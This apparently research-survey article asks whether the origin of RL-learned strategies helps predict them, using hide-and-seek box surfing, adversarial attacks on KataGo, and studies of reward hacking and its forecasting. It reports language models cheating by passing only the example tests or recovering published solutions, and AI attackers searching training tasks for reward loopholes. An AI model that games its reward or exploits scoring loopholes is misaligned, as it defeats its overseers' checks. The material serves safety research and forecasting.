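Researchers could give the same hints, one at a time, to a model trained by reinforcement learning and to its base model, and measure pass@k after each. Suppose the base model can complete the proof when told to look for a counterexample but almost never looks for one unprompted, while the trained model often does. Reinforcement learning would then have amplified the base model's tendency to look for counterexamples. If the base model failed even with every hint, it would lack some of the skill needed to carry out the proof. The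 researchers would need to repeat the test on many theorems, since success on a single proof may depend heavily on luck, and use models whose pretraining ended before the proofs were published.

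## Can knowing a strategy's origin help predict unfamiliar ones?

Most of the methods described so far explain a strategy that somebody has already noticed, which is a different task from predicting one that nobody has seen. Researchers can retrain the agent without certain human games, or search its saved copies, because they know which strategy they are looking for. Even the filter that picked out novel chess concepts in AlphaZero worked only after AlphaZero had learned them.

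Origin might still help with prediction, because people can inspect the human data. Before training a StarCraft agent, its developers can count how often players build each unit, and a good imitator should build them about as often. They have no such data for strategies that come from self-play. On this argument, developers could predict the behavior an agent learned from humans and would only have to worry about the rest.

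### Does the human record show what an agent will do?

The argument works for common behavior that later training doesn't change. It works less well for new combinations of familiar steps, because those combinations aren't in the record. An agent with 50 familiar actions can make about 312 million five-action sequences. The language model that learned to shrink strings of letters found shortcuts that were not in its pretraining data, although a forecaster could have guessed from the length limit on its answers that it would need shortcuts.

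The record also doesn't show which rare behaviors reinforcement learning will make common. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, trained small language models on programming problems with loopholes in the scoring. In one version, a program could earn full reward by passing only the example tests shown in the prompt. At first, most programs that did so were ordinary wrong solutions, and programs that just listed the expected answers were much rarer, but these eventually became the most common. Models that cheated more often before training also sometimes took longer to start cheating most of the time.

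Imitation can also produce mistakes that no person made in the recorded games. Suppose an imitator has a 1 percent chance on each move of entering a kind of position that people avoid. Over 100 moves, it has a 63 percent chance of entering at least one, and the human games contain few examples of how to continue from there. The Hanabi agents that imitated a small number of human games failed in this way, and a researcher could read all of those games without finding the fatal mistakes.

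### Which hide-and-seek strategies could people have predicted?

Strategies that an agent finds without human examples are sometimes easy to predict. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained agents by self-play in a simulated game of hide-and-seek. Teams of one to three hiders and one to three seekers played in an area with walls, boxes and ramps. Agents could grab the boxes and ramps or lock them in place. At each step, the hiders earned 1 point if all of them were out of sight and lost 1 otherwise, and the seekers earned the opposite. The seekers could not move for the first 40 percent of each game, which gave the hiders time to prepare. Agents earned no points for using the objects themselves.

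| Strategy | Games played before it appeared | What could have suggested it |
|---|---|---|
| Seekers chase and hiders run away | Few | The reward |
| Hiders build shelters from boxes and lock them | About 25 million | The reward and the movable boxes |
| Seekers use ramps to get into shelters | About 100 million | The shelters and the ramps |
| Hiders lock the ramps at the edge of the area | About 110 million | The hiders' habit of locking boxes |
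| Seekers ride on boxes ("box surfing") | About 380 million | A detail of the simulation |
| Hiders lock all the boxes before building | Later | Box surfing |

Baker and colleagues expected the progression to end with the locked ramps, so box surfing surprised them. A seeker brings a box to a locked ramp, climbs the ramp onto the box, and rides it to the hiders' shelter. This works because agents can move even when they aren't touching the ground, and a box they are holding moves with them.

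A forecaster could have inferred from the reward that the seekers needed another way over the walls, but not which one. Someone who read the simulation's code could have noticed that agents can move without touching the ground. They would still have had to work out that this detail, among many others, would let a seeker ride a box.

Earlier saved copies of the agents could already climb ramps and move boxes, which were most of the skills needed for box surfing. But about 270 million games passed between ramp locking and box surfing. A forecaster who watched the first 100 million of those games could reasonably have concluded that the agents would find no new strategies. Once surfing appeared, the hiders' response was much easier to predict, because they had already dealt with ramps by locking them.

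All six strategies came from self-play, so nobody could have used their origin to tell the predictable ones from the surprising one. The designers could anticipate shelters and ramps because they had supplied the objects and knew what people would do with them. Box surfing depended on a property of the simulation that the designers hadn't thought about. The agents exploited other flaws too, and some hiders left the play area, shielding themselves with boxes.

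The forecast would also have depended on the training conditions. Baker and colleagues plotted three runs with different random seeds and found the progression fairly robust as long as they varied the layout enough from game to game. When they varied it less, fewer strategies appeared.

### How did weak players beat superhuman Go programs?

Self-play can also leave weaknesses that nobody predicted, even in an agent that is much better than any person. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs solely to beat KataGo. Each attacker started from random weights and played against fixed copies of KataGo, beginning with older, weaker versions because an attacker that loses every game learns very slowly. It could run KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but it could not see the network's weights.

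The first attacker won 99.9 percent of its games against KataGo playing without search, by getting KataGo to pass too early. KataGo passed because it evaluated its position as far ahead. The attacker then passed too, which ended the game with a win for the attacker under the rules KataGo had trained with. The attacker's own network judged these positions accurately, so neural networks can learn to evaluate them. Wang and colleagues suspect that KataGo misjudged them because they were very different from the positions in its self-play.

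After Wang and colleagues gave KataGo a rule against early passing, their first attacker lost every game. They trained a second one, which found the "cyclic" attack. The attacker places a small group of stones that looks dead, KataGo surrounds it with a ring of its own stones, and the attacker slowly surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99 percent for most of the game and often drops only one move before the capture. A person who has played for a few months could save the ring.

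Both attackers lose to human amateurs, so they did not win by playing Go well. The table below gives results from this study and from *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024), which tested several defenses. "Visits" measures how much KataGo searches before each move. Tseng and colleagues estimate that 64 visits are enough for superhuman play.

| Program attacked | Attack | Visits | Attacker's wins |
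|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022 | Cyclic | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023, after practice with cyclic positions | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, after more practice | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defense | Cyclic | 65,536 | 42% |
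| New program with a different type of network | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

More search makes the attack harder but doesn't remove the weakness. Wang and colleagues took five positions from games KataGo lost, each at a point where it still had a chance to save the game. Even with a billion visits per position, KataGo chose a losing move in all five.

People can use the cyclic attack too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then, without help from a computer, won 14 of 15 games against the strongest KataGo-based program available on a public server. The expert even won after giving the program a nine-stone head start. Other players have used the attack against other leading programs.

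### What do shared weaknesses show about training data?

The cyclic attacker had trained only against KataGo, but it also won 6.1 percent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but a player at the attacker's level would normally never beat either program. The three programs probably didn't inherit the weakness from the same human games, because Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo learned by self-play, as KataGo mostly did.

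A second possible cause was the type of network. All these programs use convolutional networks, which process the board by combining information from small neighborhoods. KataGo's developer suggested that such a network might learn a local method for judging whether a group is safe, which then fails on large rings. Tseng and colleagues tested this by training a Go program with a transformer, a type of network that can directly relate distant parts of the board. The program learned only from its own games and, with enough search, reached the level of top human players.

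The transformer program had the same weakness. The original attacker, which had never played it, won 2.5 percent of games at 512 visits, and a retrained attacker won most games even at 65,536 visits. A commenter on *Beyond the Board*, an article about the research, had also suspected convolutions and conceded, "looks like I was wrong". *ResTNet* (2024) reports that a network combining convolutions with a transformer greatly reduced the success rate of an existing cyclic attack, which had been about 70 percent. But KataGo had also learned to stop the existing attack, and retrained attackers then beat it again.

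The transformer program shared neither games nor network type with KataGo, so similar mistakes are poor evidence of shared data. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause. An agent that plays only against copies of itself may never face an opponent that builds the trap, and so may never learn to avoid it.

Training on human games might not have helped, because large rings are rare in normal play and an imitator would see few of them. To test this, researchers could train pairs of programs that differ only in whether they learn from human games, then attack each program with the same amount of computing.

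Once researchers knew about the cyclic attack, they could predict some of the later attacks. Most of the effective new ones were variations on it, even after KataGo had practiced against earlier versions. The gift attack was an exception, in which KataGo unnecessarily let the attacker capture two stones and then couldn't recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. The designers had anticipated the rule and given KataGo's network an input marking the forbidden moves, but they hadn't anticipated this mistake.

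### How can researchers look for strategies before they appear?

If several **from-scratch twins** are trained before an agent, they can show which strategies it is likely to find. But if a strategy appears in only one run in five, there is about a one-in-three chance that none of five twins will find it. Each twin may also take as much computing to train as the agent. The transformer Go program took 563 GPU-days, and a hide-and-seek run took 34 hours on a large computing system just to reach the stage where hiders lock the ramps.

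Playing an agent against copies of itself is a poor way to find its weaknesses, because the copies may share them. A hundred copies of KataGo playing each other would probably never have revealed the cyclic attack.

For language models, researchers can instead compare separate reinforcement learning runs that start from the same base model. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) tested whether one such run predicts which problems another will learn to solve. The median correlation in per-problem improvement between runs from different groups was 0.50 for one base model and 0.33 for another. A model from an existing run predicted a new run better than any measurement of the base model did. This method needs only a few dozen answers per problem, but it doesn't predict how a model will solve the problems.

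**Opponents that look for exploits** have the best record of finding weaknesses nobody expected. The attacker that made KataGo pass early took 20 GPU-days to train, or 0.13 percent of the computing used for KataGo. The cyclic attacker took 2,223 GPU-days, or 14 percent. In the nine rounds of attack and defense, training the attackers used 18 times as much computing as training the defenders. AlphaStar's exploiters served a similar purpose during its training. *MADRID*, a method described in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), searches directly for situations in which an agent plays badly, without training an opponent.

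These searches can show that a weakness exists, but finding none doesn't show that the agent is safe. They can also miss weaknesses that appear later in training. An attack that worked against an early copy of KataGo did not transfer well to later copies.

Language model developers now run similar searches on training tasks before a model practices on them. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes using AI attackers to look for ways to earn reward without doing the work. Some attackers could see the scoring rules, while others saw only the task. One judge checked whether an answer met the scoring criteria, and another checked whether it achieved the real goal. If the judges disagreed, the task might have a loophole. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a search for another language model that was guided by shortcuts from earlier experiments, such as recovering a published solution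 from stored files. Known exploits probably make a search better at finding similar ones, but may not help much in finding one as unusual as box surfing.

### Can researchers predict which rare behaviors will grow?

A behavior that already appears occasionally is easier to forecast. In the simplest case, the model stays the same and only the number of uses increases. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated how likely each of many test questions was to produce a harmful answer, then extrapolated from the riskiest ones. Suppose the riskiest of 100 questions has a 1 in 10⁸ chance of producing one, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1 in 10⁴ chance. Their method assumes that the exponent shrinks by the same factor with each tenfold increase in questions. Here it halves from 8 to 4, so the riskiest of 10,000 should have about a 1 in 10², or 1 in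 100, chance. In tests that used 900 questions to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the actual risk.

Reinforcement learning changes the model, so a forecast also has to take the reward into account. Reflection AI used an equation similar to one from population genetics. If p is the share of answers that show a behavior, then

rate of change of log [p / (1 − p)] = C × g × p × (1 − p)

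Here g measures how much more reward the behavior earns than other answers to the same prompt, and C is a constant for the training method. If two behaviors have the same g, one that starts at 1 percent takes about eight times as long to reach 50 percent as one that starts at 10 percent. But if the initially rarer behavior's g is ten times as large, it reaches 50 percent first.

Knowing where a behavior came from can help here, because the human data largely determine the starting p and the reward determines g. Someone who inspected only the human data would know p but not g. This method cannot forecast some behaviors, because in the equation a behavior with p at zero never grows, and researchers may miss a very rare one when they measure p.

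Reflection AI fitted the constant to one training run and used a related equation to predict how much each part of the reward would improve in 318 runs. The predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the results, compared with 0.46 for predictions based only on pass@k before training. The equation for behaviors also predicted whether certain unwanted behaviors, such as unnecessary formatting, would become more or less common under different rewards.

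Deng and colleagues forecast the first training step at which at least half of a model's answers involved cheating. They fitted a simulator to ten training runs of a small model, then used it to predict that step for a larger model under eight kinds of training. The typical error was 11.3 percent. Using five real runs of the larger model to predict five others gave an error of 23.5 percent, partly because the median of five runs is noisy. The study's 325 runs took about 28 GPU-hours each on average.

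They also made predictions before training. The simulator helped them choose four ways of ordering the practice problems, and in real training, cheating became dominant 96.6 percent later on average with these than with four standard orderings. This is strong evidence that such forecasts can be useful, at least for two kinds of cheating on one type of task.

Saved copies of a model can also give early warning of cheating during training. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) scores how far a model has learned to pursue a faulty reward. On average, the score reached 0.35 about 40 steps before the model was cheating in a quarter of its answers. The score predicted later cheating even among copies that still rarely cheated.

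Warning signs chosen after the fact can be misleading. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) tested forecasts of sudden new abilities in 466 small training runs, with some of the tests fixed in advance. One group of probes looked very strong at first but failed its planned confirmation test. The same measurements that prevented false alarms stopped working when the researchers changed the training conditions.

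Deng and colleagues had to define each kind of cheating and write a detector for it before they could forecast it. Nobody could have done this for box surfing without first thinking of it. General measurements partly avoid this problem. Baker and colleagues tracked how far boxes moved during each game, and the distance rose slightly as the seekers learned to surf. A researcher who noticed the rise could have watched those games to see what the seekers were doing.
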